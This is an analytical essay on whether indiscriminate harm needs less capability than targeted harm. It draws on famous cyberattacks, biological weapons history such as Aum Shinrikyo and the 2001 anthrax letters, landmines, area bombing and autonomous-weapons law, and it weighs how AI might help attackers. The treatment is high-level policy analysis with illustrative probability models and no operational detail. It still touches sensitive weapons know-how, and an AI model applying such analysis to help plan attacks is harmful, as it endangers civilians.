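The best-known attacks differ in who carried them out as well as in how far they spread.

| Event | Who did it, and with what | What they wanted | What happened | Published damage estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | One graduate student, working alone | A harmless map of the network | About 6,000 computers slowed down or stopped | $100,000 to $10 million |
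| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | The United States and Israel, with years of work and detailed intelligence | Broken centrifuges at Natanz, without discovery | About 1,000 centrifuges broke | None for the plant |
| WannaCry, 2017 | North Korea, with a stolen American tool | Ransom from anyone who would pay | More than 200,000 computers locked, in about 150 countries | Hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion |
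| NotPetya, 2017 | Russia's GRU, with adapted criminal code and the same stolen tool | Economic disruption in Ukraine | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine, and victims in 65 countries | About $10 billion |

These damage estimates are rough. The upper end of the US General Accounting Office's range for the Morris worm is a hundred times the lower end. The $4 billion for WannaCry is a risk-modelling company's estimate of how high the losses could go. Britain's health department calculated that WannaCry cost the National Health Service £92 million, most of it spent on computer systems after the attack. The attackers collected about $140,000 in ransom worldwide. The $10 billion for NotPetya comes from the White House, and the shipping company Maersk alone expected to lose up to $300 million.

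Maschmeyer cites an estimate that NotPetya reduced Ukraine's 2017 economic output by about 0.5%. Ukraine's output that year was roughly $112 billion, so the loss was less than $600 million. Lost output and repair bills are different things, but on these figures most of the cost fell outside Ukraine, the country Russia was fighting.

Only WannaCry clearly counts as indiscriminate harm. Robert Morris, the student who released the 1988 worm, didn't set out to damage anything, and Stuxnet was targeted. NotPetya is harder to classify. Maschmeyer cites forensic evidence that Sandworm underestimated how far the program would spread, which would make it a fairly selective attack that went wrong. Other analysts think Russia was warning foreign companies not to do business in Ukraine, in which case hitting a much larger group of victims would have counted as success. Nobody outside the Russian government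 knows which explanation is right.

So NotPetya, which has the largest damage estimate of the four, shows how expensive a loss of control can be, but not that people who want indiscriminate harm can easily cause $10 billion in damage.

### Low capability or borrowed capability

WannaCry and NotPetya are some evidence against the idea that indiscriminate harm takes little ability. State hackers were behind both attacks, and both used a tool that, according to Microsoft's president, was stolen from the US National Security Agency. If little ability were enough, we would expect amateurs to have caused more of the worst damage.

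Morris worked alone, but he was a gifted programmer, and he released his worm onto a small network whose users largely trusted each other. His case is poor evidence of what one person could do to today's internet, which has far more defences and far more that could break.

WannaCry relied mostly on borrowed capability. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the American tool in April 2017, and the attack followed in May. Its operators needed the skill to use the tool, but somebody else had done the hardest work. NotPetya was also partly borrowed, because Sandworm had adapted existing criminal software. A Ukrainian security expert told Maschmeyer that the result was "technically simple", although he also credited the hackers with a spark of genius in how they delivered it.

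Reusing other people's tools helps indiscriminate attackers more than attackers with a specific target. A stolen tool works wherever the weakness it exploits exists, so someone who will accept any victim can use it on whatever it reaches. Someone who wants to ruin one company can use it only if that company has the weakness. Knowledge about a target is also much less reusable than software. A handful of researchers at private companies took Stuxnet apart, more or less in their spare time, and other attackers could learn from its methods, but its makers' knowledge of the layout of Natanz was of little use against anyone else.

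This partly supports the claim. An indiscriminate attacker only has to supply whatever part of the required capability other people haven't already built and left within his reach. That part can shrink overnight when a powerful tool leaks, and grow again as owners fix the weakness the tool exploits. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, but the attack still worked because so many owners hadn't installed it. An article in War on the Rocks discusses the risk that criminals and other states will copy malware from state operations, but adds that such fears may be exaggerated and the effects temporary.

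AI could become another source of borrowed ability, one that doesn't depend on a leak. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (Schneier on Security) that computers have long been separating skill from ability. "Script kiddies", for example, could do damage by running attack tools they didn't understand. Schneier thinks AI is quickly widening this gap, because most of today's systems can carry out attacks with little guidance, although they do better when skilled people use them. If he is right, tests of what a person knows would become less and less useful for predicting what that person can do.

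### If tailoring becomes cheap

AI may also help the careful attacker, perhaps more than the indiscriminate one. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that large language models will change the economics of cybercrime. Until now, they say, attackers have had to choose between breadth, like Herley's Carl, and depth, like his Klara, because human effort was too expensive for both.

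Their model is simple:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of preparing it

Suppose a criminal makes an average of 10 cents for each user of a program he attacks, and preparation costs $200,000. If the program has ten million users, he earns $1 million, a profit of $800,000. A program with 10,000 users would bring in only $1,000, so attacking it is profitable only if preparation costs less than that. The smaller program may well be cheaper to attack, but probably not 200 times cheaper. So he attacks popular software, and he treats every victim alike because studying each one would cost more than it would bring in.

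A language model could change two terms in the formula. It could lower the cost of preparation, making software with few users worth attacking, and raise the profit per victim by working out what each person would pay most to protect. Carlini and colleagues conclude that ordinary people may need precautions that previously only officials, dissidents and the rich needed.

Their claim covers only attackers who want money, and assumes a competent criminal group that can trade time for money. They didn't expect the models of early 2025 to help states much, since states already had the resources they needed. They also thought that all the attacks they described were probably still too expensive to be profitable, although the price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. Some of these limits are now out of date. In 2025 they wrote that models were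 worse than human experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses, but Schneier's description from 2026 is already very different.

If they are right, the gap between targeted and indiscriminate harm still doesn't directly close, because a tailored attack isn't necessarily a selective one. The criminals in their model have no interest in particular people and want to reach "as many profitable targets as possible". The attack adapts to each victim after reaching them. This tailoring makes indiscriminate attacks more harmful per person and exposes people who were previously not worth the effort of attacking.

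AI should still help attackers who pick their victims. In Herley's comparison, Klara lost to Carl because she had to spend an hour of work on each victim. If a model does that work for a few cents, she can approach far more people and have the model sort them by value instead of guessing their value in advance. In this respect, the gap between targeted and indiscriminate attacks does narrow, perhaps by a lot.

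Unreliable AI is more useful to attackers who don't care whom they hit. Carlini and colleagues note that models make mistakes, but say this hardly matters to a criminal, because if 10% of attempts fail he loses only 10% of the value. That reasoning depends on having many interchangeable victims. An attacker with one target may get only one chance, and if he also has to spare bystanders, a single mistake by the model could ruin the operation. Better models would reduce the indiscriminate attacker's advantage, and Healey quotes Maschmeyer as allowing that AI might improve control over large attacks by helping to map networks.

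### Trying the same target many times

An attacker who doesn't care which target he hits also benefits from having many to try, an advantage that AI could weaken. In the earlier example of 500 targets, an attacker who needed a particular one could catch up only if each repeated attempt had an independent chance of success, which is usually not the case. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that when a worm or a network of hijacked computers attacks one target, the attempts typically all fail or all succeed because they are all the same. AI agents creative enough to make every attempt different would give the attacker those independent chances.

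Lohn works out how well layers of defence would hold up. Let p be the chance that any one layer fails, n the number of layers and N the number of independent attempts. An attempt succeeds only if every layer fails, so the chance of at least one success is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If each layer of defense fails 43% of the time, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99.9% chance of getting through five layers, about a 10% chance of getting through ten, and less than a 0.2% chance of getting through fifteen. The number of attempts an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of layers, so a defender can offset a very large increase in attempts by adding a few more layers.

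The result still holds if attackers learn from their failures, as long as the defender has some chance of catching them at each attempt. Lohn considers 100,000 attackers facing fifteen defences, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection on each attempt. The chance that any of them gets through undetected is below 5%. Doubling the number of defences lowers it to roughly one in 100 million.

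Lohn's models, which he calls simplifications, assume that layers of defence fail independently, and real ones may not. Many organisations also have few layers. Healey, writing in 2022, thought that only a "security one percent" could afford defences based on AI. If so, endless varied attempts would achieve little against well-protected systems and a great deal against the rest, so attackers who need to breach a particular well-protected system would gain the least.

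### What attackers did with AI in 2026

Reports of AI-aided attacks have multiplied. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online tracker, lists 289 since 2023, including 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. It records AI carrying out part of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. These are counts of published reports, so some of the increase may come from companies and journalists looking harder for such attacks.

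Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has made attacks broader. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with victims in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that AI was making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they weren't exploiting any new kinds of weakness. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports the same pattern in research released around the Black Hat security conference in August. In *BOSSAI*, the security company Acronis describes a single operator who used twelve AI agents against organisations in eleven countries, a reach that would once have suggested a sizeable team.

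There is also evidence that some attackers choose their targets. *AI Cyberattacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that some use AI to pick out high-value targets, which is the sorting that Herley found so difficult. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes hackers linked to China, who may well have particular victims in mind, although the headline is also about scale and speed. In Switzerland, four of the first five confirmed attacks with AI agents succeeded, and two of those four breached operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). That could mean the attackers wanted infrastructure, or that they tried many targets and happened to get into these.

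Early AI-aided crime was also often targeted. At least seven of the tracker's 27 cases from 2024 involve a faked voice or video of a particular executive or official, and several of those were attempts to fool staff at one company. Imitating someone's boss convincingly is a highly tailored form of fraud. Attacks that AI partly runs itself have grown since then, which may have made AI-aided crime broader, but the published totals sort incidents by how much the AI did and how good the evidence is, not by how the attackers chose their victims. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) describes a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, but that study also set out to examine attackers' methods rather than how they chose victims.

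Published reports could make either selective or broad attacks look rarer than they are. Selective attacks are probably underreported, because an attacker who quietly enters a single ministry is less likely to be noticed than one who hits hundreds of organisations. But a broad campaign may count as a single incident however many victims it has.

Amazon has described an attacker who used AI tools to break into organisations around the world and, as Cybersecurity Dive reports, showed little interest in particular countries or industries. Amazon's CJ Moses wrote that the attacker's advantage was efficiency and scale, not deeper technical skill. The attacker gave up on hardened targets and tried easier ones, whereas someone who needed to get into a particular network would have had to keep looking for a way in.

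## Biological weapons: no need for control, but a high minimum

Stuxnet's makers could write a program that did its damage only at Natanz, but people who release a contagious disease can't choose who catches it. Partly for this reason, several governments developed biological weapons and then found little use for them. An attacker who doesn't care who dies doesn't need that control, but he still has to produce a weapon that works. The few published cases suggest that this was hard even for people with plenty of money or training.

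### What governments needed

In October 1969, while the Nixon administration was deciding what to do with America's biological weapons, National Security Council staff set out the options in a top-secret paper. They thought the weapons were fairly cheap and that virtually any industrial nation could make the basic ingredients. But they also called the weapons "relatively uncontrollable", because nobody could be confident of confining the effects even within a large target area, and "relatively unreliable", because the effects were hard to predict.

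The staff therefore saw no clear military use for lethal biological weapons. They thought such weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war and too slow for retaliation. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the armed services, wanted to keep only defensive research. In November Nixon renounced the weapons, citing their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

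The Defense Department wanted to keep chemical weapons as a deterrent. Chemical and biological weapons both caused political problems, so the department's different advice on the two suggests that it objected to biological weapons largely on military grounds.

The same paper separates military usefulness from the ability to kill. The staff didn't think an enemy could achieve a strategic military objective by using biological weapons in secret, but they accepted that secret use could kill a large part of the American population.

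A government that starts an epidemic abroad may also infect its own soldiers nearby, its allies across the border and, through trade and travel, its population at home. A writer in War on the Rocks calls these "boomerang risks that deter rational actors". Japan, the only country that has used biological weapons on a large scale, seems to have learned this in China in 1942. According to one Japanese prisoner, more than 1,700 Japanese soldiers died after advancing into an area their own army had attacked with biological weapons.

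A government and an indifferent attacker both need a weapon that works, but only the government needs to limit whom it harms. Let q be the chance of producing a working weapon, and r the chance that a working weapon spares everyone the government wants to spare. The government succeeds with probability q × r, and the indifferent attacker with probability q.

To use invented numbers, if r is one in a hundred and q is one in a thousand, an attacker who doesn't care who dies is a hundred times as likely to succeed as one who does, but still fails 999 times out of 1,000. Official doubts about control are evidence that r is low but very weak evidence about q, so they can't settle whether the task is easy.

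Greater skill raises q, but it may do little for r if the weapon spreads by itself. A government might therefore never get an acceptable chance of success, however capable it became. The gap between discriminating and indiscriminate harm would then be enormous, even though indiscriminate harm would still be very hard.

### Small programmes, chosen victims

Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count only about two dozen countries with organised biological weapons programmes since 1900, and never more than ten at once. Most of these programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never had effective weapons. The Soviet programme was much larger, with tens of thousands of staff over more than six decades. As far as Cross and Carus know, only the Soviet Union and the United States ever developed the means for large-scale attacks.

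Some of these programmes began without a clear military purpose. Influential scientists persuaded governments that biological weapons were possible but had only vague ideas of how an army would use them, and the justification sometimes came later. Historians have found so little evidence of how the Soviet Union planned to use its biological weapons in battle that they question whether it had a doctrine.

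After the Second World War, governments that wanted to kill particular people avoided weapons that spread. Most programmes belonged to intelligence and security services that wanted to assassinate opponents, and their assassins always used toxins, which are poisons from living organisms. Cross and Carus know of only one case in which anyone considered using an infectious agent.

Cross and Carus think that states have rarely used biological weapons because the weapons have little military use, and that this also made them easy to ban. They disagree with the scholar Michelle Bentley, who gives more weight to a moral taboo. The two explanations are hard to separate, because governments lose little by condemning a weapon they don't want. The Soviet Union continued its programme long after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Either some of its leaders thought the weapons were worth having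 despite the lack of control over their effects, or the programme survived for bureaucratic reasons.

There is little evidence on motives. Cross and Carus admit that we seldom know why a government started a programme, and Western intelligence agencies badly underestimated the Soviet one. Their argument is most convincing for large releases of contagious disease, which they think COVID-19 has made even less attractive to governments. They say such a release is in nobody's interest, "apart from a hypothetical apocalyptic group". Lack of control wouldn't deter such a group, but it would still need to be able to produce the weapon.

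### Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 letters

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader preached a coming apocalypse, is the closest known example. It tried repeatedly to attack people with biological weapons in the early 1990s. In the other well-known case, someone posted letters containing anthrax in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked at an army biodefence laboratory, sent them.

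| | Aum Shinrikyo's biological attempts | The 2001 letters |
|---|---|---|
| People | A small team within a cult of roughly 10,000 members in Japan | One government scientist, according to the FBI |
| Money | The cult's total assets were probably worth hundreds of millions of dollars | No reliable figure, but Ivins had access to a professional laboratory |
| Time | About five years, from 1990 to 1995 | Letters posted in September and October 2001, after a long scientific career |
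| Outcome | No confirmed deaths | Five deaths and 17 other infections |

Aum was clearly willing to kill strangers. In 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin, a chemical weapon, in the Tokyo subway. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), in which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, makes the case for worrying about AI and biological weapons, gives the toll as 14 dead and hundreds injured. But the cult's biological attempts are good evidence that indifference to the victims doesn't make the task easy. It had money, members and several years, and as far as anyone has established, it killed nobody with disease.

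The cult's wealth makes its failure look more striking than it was. Aum also ran businesses, recruited abroad and pursued other weapons, so its total assets are a poor guide to what it spent on biology. It was also a single organisation with an unusual leader, and another group with the same resources might have done better or worse.

The 2001 anthrax letters are the better test of selectivity, because the sender chose the addressees but couldn't confine the harm to them. The letters that investigators recovered were addressed to a television presenter, a newspaper editor and two senators, none of whom died. The five people who died were two postal workers, a photo editor at another publisher, a hospital worker and a 94-year-old woman.

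If Ivins wanted the addressees dead, his attack failed completely as targeted harm and killed five other people. Investigators suspected that he instead wanted to revive support for the vaccine research he worked on. Frightening the country would have served that purpose no matter who fell ill, so if they were right, the attack was closer to indiscriminate harm and largely worked. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, so no court tested the FBI's account of who sent the letters or why.

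The case also gives mixed evidence about the minimum capability needed. If the FBI was right, one person could kill without a large organisation, but he was a specialist with professional facilities. He may not have tried to kill more people, so the death toll doesn't show how many he could have killed. The letter-writer killed five people and Aum's biological team apparently killed none, but the two cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

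### The dispute over hands-on skill

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, gives the best recent argument that the minimum remains high. She writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that people have said since the 1980s that each new biological technology would let untrained people make weapons. She thinks they confuse information with ability. Written instructions leave out tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't fully put into words and may not know they have.

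Individuals hold some of this knowledge and pass it on by working side by side for a long time. Some of it exists only in a team and disappears when the team breaks up. Organisations also have habits that help their staff learn or stop them from learning. No one person can have all of this knowledge, and secret groups find it especially hard to build up because their precautions against discovery also make it harder for members to learn from each other.

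Her main example is a Soviet facility that received detailed documents and samples for a weapon that another Soviet institute had designed. The facility still needed five years and a visit from the designers to produce it. On this view, an AI model that gave perfect instructions would provide more of the kind of information the facility already had.

This is strong evidence about state weapons, but states wanted weapons that an army could rely on. Cross and Carus quote two other researchers who say that programmes "useful for military purposes" need a sophisticated organisation, but an attacker who would accept an unreliable weapon might need less than the Soviet facility did. Aum's failure suggests that a lower standard doesn't automatically make the task easy, though we can't tell from one case how much difference it makes.

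Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and so create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who managed complex technical work while preparing a bomb, and conclude that language models can put into words much of what such projects need. They also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a biological test case. The Norwegian example shows that one determined attacker could learn difficult practical work, but a bomb isn't a biological weapon, and we can't learn from one successful case how many others tried and failed. Even if a model's guidance is accurate, a beginner may not be able to follow it.

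Amodei thinks people with the ability to cause a plague rarely want to, because they tend to have stable careers and a lot to lose, while those who want to kill at random usually lack the skill. AI could make up for that lack by guiding an average person through a long process, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in some relevant areas. By January 2026 he believed they were close to being able, without safeguards, to help someone with a general scientific education through the whole process.

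Amodei also argues that sceptics keep underestimating how fast AI improves. They first said that models offered nothing beyond a search engine, he writes, and once that was no longer true, they said that models couldn't help with the practical work from beginning to end. But the latest objection could still be right even though earlier ones have weakened, just as the current alarm could be justified despite the earlier false alarms that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley lists.

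#### One skill or all of them

Tripling a small chance still leaves a small chance. A model's effect on a whole project depends on how many parts of the project it improves. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack requires five separate skills and a group has a 20% chance of managing each one.

| What the model does | One group's chance of success | Chance that at least one of 100 groups succeeds |
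|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03% | 3% |
| Triples the chance for one skill | 0.1% | 9% |
| Triples the chance for all five | 8% | Over 99.9% |

Help with a single skill makes each group three times as likely to succeed, while equal help with all five makes it 243 times as likely. This is why Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to assessments that cover only the early, design-related part of a weapons project, and why Amodei worries about a model that can help throughout. They disagree mostly about whether the model can help with every part of the work, including the parts done by hand.

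The calculation assumes that the five skills are independent, but a group may be good at all five because it is capable, or fail at all five because it can't organise itself. The assumption probably doesn't bias the result consistently in either direction. The column for 100 groups also assumes that 100 groups try, and nothing in the historical record suggests that so many have.

#### What would count as evidence

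Part of the disagreement is about what "tacit knowledge" means. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center say that language models can substitute for "previously tacit knowledge". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that any tacit knowledge a model can provide is the kind that people could have written down anyway. Both can be right if only some of the skills that used to take years of experience can be put into words.

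She makes two further objections, and AI progress affects them differently. The first is that beginners can't spot a model's mistakes, which matters less as models make fewer of them. The second is that even faultless instructions don't give anyone manual skill or experience of local conditions. A better model may partly compensate by answering questions as problems arise, but the user still has to notice and describe them.

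Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, took a position between the two camps. They found that AI companies' tests didn't properly address sceptics' doubts about physical skill and access to facilities, but they thought the sceptics somewhat overstated the importance of physical skill, since not all tacit knowledge is physical. They concluded that the evidence didn't show that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that the danger was plausible enough to justify Anthropic's precautions.

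CSIS reports that a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect from mid-2025 models on completing a multistage task. That supports the sceptics, but only about beginners using those models. Today's models are much stronger, and the trial can't show how much they would help someone who already has relevant training.

The sceptics' case may be weakest for people with some training. CSIS doubts that a malicious beginner will soon be able to make a biological weapon, but thinks AI may strengthen the abilities that a well-resourced laboratory or a capable insider already has. The sender of the 2001 letters was such an insider, if the FBI was right about who sent them.

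Models are also starting to do more of the work themselves. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a team at RAND has been studying how AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, could reduce the expertise that biological weapons require. That week Anthropic had announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic acknowledged that such abilities are dangerous as well as promising, and doesn't offer them to general users of its most capable model. The result is impressive evidence about design, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is mostly about the steps that follow design.

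### Selectivity or scale

The historical cases can be sorted by how selective the attackers were and how much harm they did or prepared to do. Another case is from 1984, when members of a religious community in Oregon who wanted to keep local voters at home made about 750 people ill and killed nobody.

| | Chosen victims | Whoever was within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Limited harm | Security services killed individual opponents with toxins | The Oregon group made about 750 people ill |
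| Mass death | No known case that spared everyone else | Japan attacked Chinese communities, and the two superpowers prepared for large-scale attacks |

When the harm is limited, selectivity doesn't seem to explain much of the difference in effort. Small state teams killed chosen people, and a small private group made strangers ill. The comparison is rough, because the state teams had government support and killed their victims, but it doesn't suggest that choosing a victim required a programme as large as the Soviet one.

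Scale made a much bigger difference. Most state programmes had fewer than 100 staff, while the Soviet one had tens of thousands. Some of that gap reflects military standards and bureaucracy rather than what mass killing requires. Even so, the largest known efforts went into weapons that could harm great numbers of people, and targeted killing with toxins took far less. A mass attack therefore needed more capability than an assassination, even though it was indiscriminate.

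Selectivity matters most in the table's empty cell. A government that wants to kill many enemies with a contagious disease, and nobody else, may find that no amount of skill is enough. An attacker willing to kill indiscriminately avoids that problem but still has to make a weapon that works. On the evidence so far, most of the reluctance to use these weapons came from the difficulty of confining them to a target, though most of the effort spent on them went into achieving scale.

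An attacker who uses a contagious disease doesn't have to reach each victim, so a group that managed to start an epidemic might cause far more harm than we would expect from its size and effort. This resembles the earlier example in which 500 targets shared one defence, where the attacker would probably harm nobody but might harm everyone. Amodei points out that neither Aum's subway attack nor the 2001 letters used a contagious agent, and thinks that making or obtaining one was beyond the attackers' abilities. We therefore can't judge from the known attacks how much harm such a group would do if it started an epidemic.

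If AI does supply missing expertise, it will make both careful and careless attackers more likely to produce a weapon, but even the careful ones will still be unable to control a contagious disease. The added danger would come mainly from people who don't need control. Amodei concedes that some killers may be deterred because they can't choose their victims and might infect themselves. He also expects that advances in biology could eventually allow more selective attacks, which would weaken that deterrent and give governments a reason to reconsider weapons they had dismissed as useless.

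## Autonomous weapons: telling targets apart is the hard part

An attacker can aim a bomb, unlike a contagious disease, if he knows where to send it. In the Second World War, air forces often couldn't hit the place they were aiming at. Accurate weapons are now fairly cheap, so the harder problem is knowing who or what is at that place. A weapon that attacks without a human decision has to distinguish targets from everyone else on its own. It doesn't need that ability if its user doesn't care who gets hurt, and the oldest autonomous weapons didn't have it.

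### Weapons that select no one

A person sets off an anti-personnel landmine by stepping on it or coming close. Nobody decides at that moment to attack them, and the mine explodes whether they are a soldier or a farmer. Mines need almost no technology, and poor armies and militias use them widely. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), the latest yearly survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines found new use by non-government groups in twelve countries.

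The survey recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, 84% of them civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls that total the highest since 2020. Myanmar, where both sides in the civil war lay mines, had 1,891 casualties. Syria's total rose by more than half, to 1,602, in the year after the Assad government fell, because people were returning to places that still had mines and other explosives.

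The 84% probably makes mines look less effective against soldiers than they are, because armies at war tend to hide their losses and the count includes unexploded shells and bombs as well as mines. But a weapon that still injures people after the fighting has stopped isn't under anyone's control.

Most of this isn't indiscriminate harm as defined here. An army that mines a border wants to stop enemy soldiers and gains nothing when a child loses a leg there ten years later. Like the officer who releases a pathogen at enemy barracks, it wants discriminating harm but has chosen a weapon that can't discriminate. The army can partly compensate by fencing and mapping the minefield, keeping civilians out, and clearing it after the war. These precautions take money and labour that an attacker who would accept any victim doesn't need to spend, and clearing mines usually costs far more than laying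 them.

However, that attacker would struggle to cause harm on a large scale with mines. People typically place them by hand, as Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) notes, so laying twice as many takes roughly twice as much work, as with Klara's attacks. Myanmar's mine casualties come from years of mine-laying by large armed forces.

### When bombers couldn't find the target

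In 1941 the British government checked whether its night bombers were hitting their targets in Germany and occupied France. D. M. Butt, a civil servant, examined more than 600 photographs taken from the bombers during raids in June and July. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, only one in ten had. About a third of the aircraft sent out hadn't claimed to attack their target, so only about one in five of the total got that close.

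For a rough idea of what the Butt Report implied, suppose that a third of the attacking bombers scattered their loads evenly over a circle with a five-mile radius, an area of about 79 square miles, and the rest missed it. A factory covering a tenth of a square mile would receive about one load in 2,400, while a city covering 20 square miles would receive about one in 12. With the same aircraft and crews, Bomber Command could therefore hit its target 200 times as often if it counted the whole city as the target.

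In February 1942 Britain's Air Ministry told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of enemy civilians, especially industrial workers, and area bombing of German cities followed. Britain still wanted to hit a particular group, Germans in industrial cities, but it accepted much less selectivity because it couldn't achieve more.

The Butt Report's findings on inaccuracy help explain why Britain adopted area bombing, but they weren't the only reason. Some British commanders had believed since the 1920s that bombing could break a nation's will, and German bombers had already attacked British cities. Britain also continued area bombing late in the war, when navigation had become much better, so the report doesn't explain why the policy lasted so long.

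Area bombing was also difficult. It took thousands of aircraft, and more than 55,000 Bomber Command aircrew died in the war. Lower selectivity made each bomb load more likely to hit something that counted as a target, but destroying whole cities still took the resources of a great power.

### What the law asks of a machine

Diplomats have spent years discussing rules for weapons that choose their own targets. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a UN-backed group of government experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. A weapon still counts if a person has set the type of target in advance. A simple landmine probably wouldn't qualify, because it can't identify a target.

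*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests the military decisions of language models, describes three requirements that the law of war places on an attack. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality means weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage before attacking. Precaution means taking practical steps to reduce that harm when planning and carrying out the attack.

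Recognising an object is only part of judging whether it can lawfully be attacked. If an ammunition truck is parked beside a clinic, a machine might identify the truck correctly, but judging proportionality also requires knowing how many people are in the clinic and how much the ammunition matters to the battle. The ammunition's importance depends on the commander's plans and can't be determined from an image. People's legal status can also change within seconds. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, although he's wearing the same uniform.

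The law doesn't require the machine to make these judgements. The experts' draft says that legal obligations fall on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines", so a commander has to decide whether using a particular weapon in a particular place would be lawful. The draft would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also have states restrict the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. States would also have to make sure that people can switch the weapon off in time, and stop it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.

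Restricting the area helps because the same system makes very different mistakes in different places. In the table below, an imaginary system identifies 95% of fighters and mislabels 5% of civilians as fighters. It scans 2,000 people in each place.

| | Town with few fighters | Front line with few civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters present | 100 | 1,900 |
| Civilians present | 1,900 | 100 |
| Fighters labelled as fighters | 95 | 1,805 |
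| Civilians labelled as fighters | 95 | 5 |
| Civilians' share of everyone labelled a fighter | 50% | 0.3% |

A commander could justifiably rely on this system at the front but not in the town, where half the people it picked out would be civilians. Herley's criminals had the same difficulty when good victims were rare. An attacker who would accept any target doesn't need the labels, so errors in them don't affect him.

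### How well machines do it

Published tests suggest that AI models can easily tell apart things that look different but are much worse at telling apart things that look alike. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three models that can interpret images played a simulated game against hostile drones. Each object had a 70% chance of being hostile, a 15% chance of being a bird and a 15% chance of being a harmless civilian drone. Over 240 games, the models attacked at most one bird, but each attacked civilian drones dozens of times, in some cases over a hundred.

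Birds and civilian drones were equally common, so the difference came from how they looked. The models could recognise a bird by its outline, but a civilian drone was similar in shape to a hostile one, so they had to notice its colour, markings or build. The pictures in the game always contained those clues, whereas a photograph of a man in ordinary clothes may contain nothing that shows whether he is a fighter. In the civil wars Kalyvas studied, armies often couldn't identify fighters by looking more closely and needed a neighbour to point them out.

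An earlier test, *BEDI* (2025), measured how well models interpret images taken from drones, and they generally did poorly. Open models, which anyone can download, did worse than closed ones. On a question about the relative positions of objects, several open models almost never gave the right answer. These scores are out of date, because models have improved a great deal since spring 2025. The gap between open and closed models may have lasted longer, since the best open models are still some months behind, but they may now be far better than the best closed models were in 2025.

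Evidence from real wars is much thinner. Armies have little reason to publish how often their autonomous weapons choose the wrong target, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether a person or a machine made the choice. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few places but aren't yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that general-purpose AI systems fail in new ways and are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. These weaknesses matter particularly for telling targets apart, because a system that scores well in tests may still fail when an enemy is trying to fool it.

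The tests suggest that recognising a general kind of object takes much less ability than recognising which objects of that kind are lawful targets. They don't establish whether machines can meet the legal standard.

### Fishman's two arguments

Fishman lists three practical problems with weapons that select their own targets, and expects all three to restrain states more than terrorists. The weapons may be imprecise, they waste money and opportunities when their complicated systems fail, and hitting the wrong target does political, social and moral damage.

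This is why Fishman thinks cheap weapons and weaker open models may be good enough for terrorist groups, which are also used to seeking political gain from attacks that achieve little militarily. Open models cost nothing, and nobody can supervise them once they are on a user's own computer. Fishman doubts that such models could change much on the front in Ukraine, where both sides hide and use countermeasures, and he worries more about attacks on civilians.

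The argument is stronger on imprecision than on failure or fallout. Failure may matter more to a small group than to a rich army, because the army can afford to lose a hundred drones while the group may be caught after its first failed attempt. Fishman answers that less demanding attackers can use cheaper weapons. That reduces the money lost when an attack fails, but not the risk of arrest. He also says that many terrorist groups carefully limit their violence, so those groups would have reason to worry about the fallout from hitting the wrong people.

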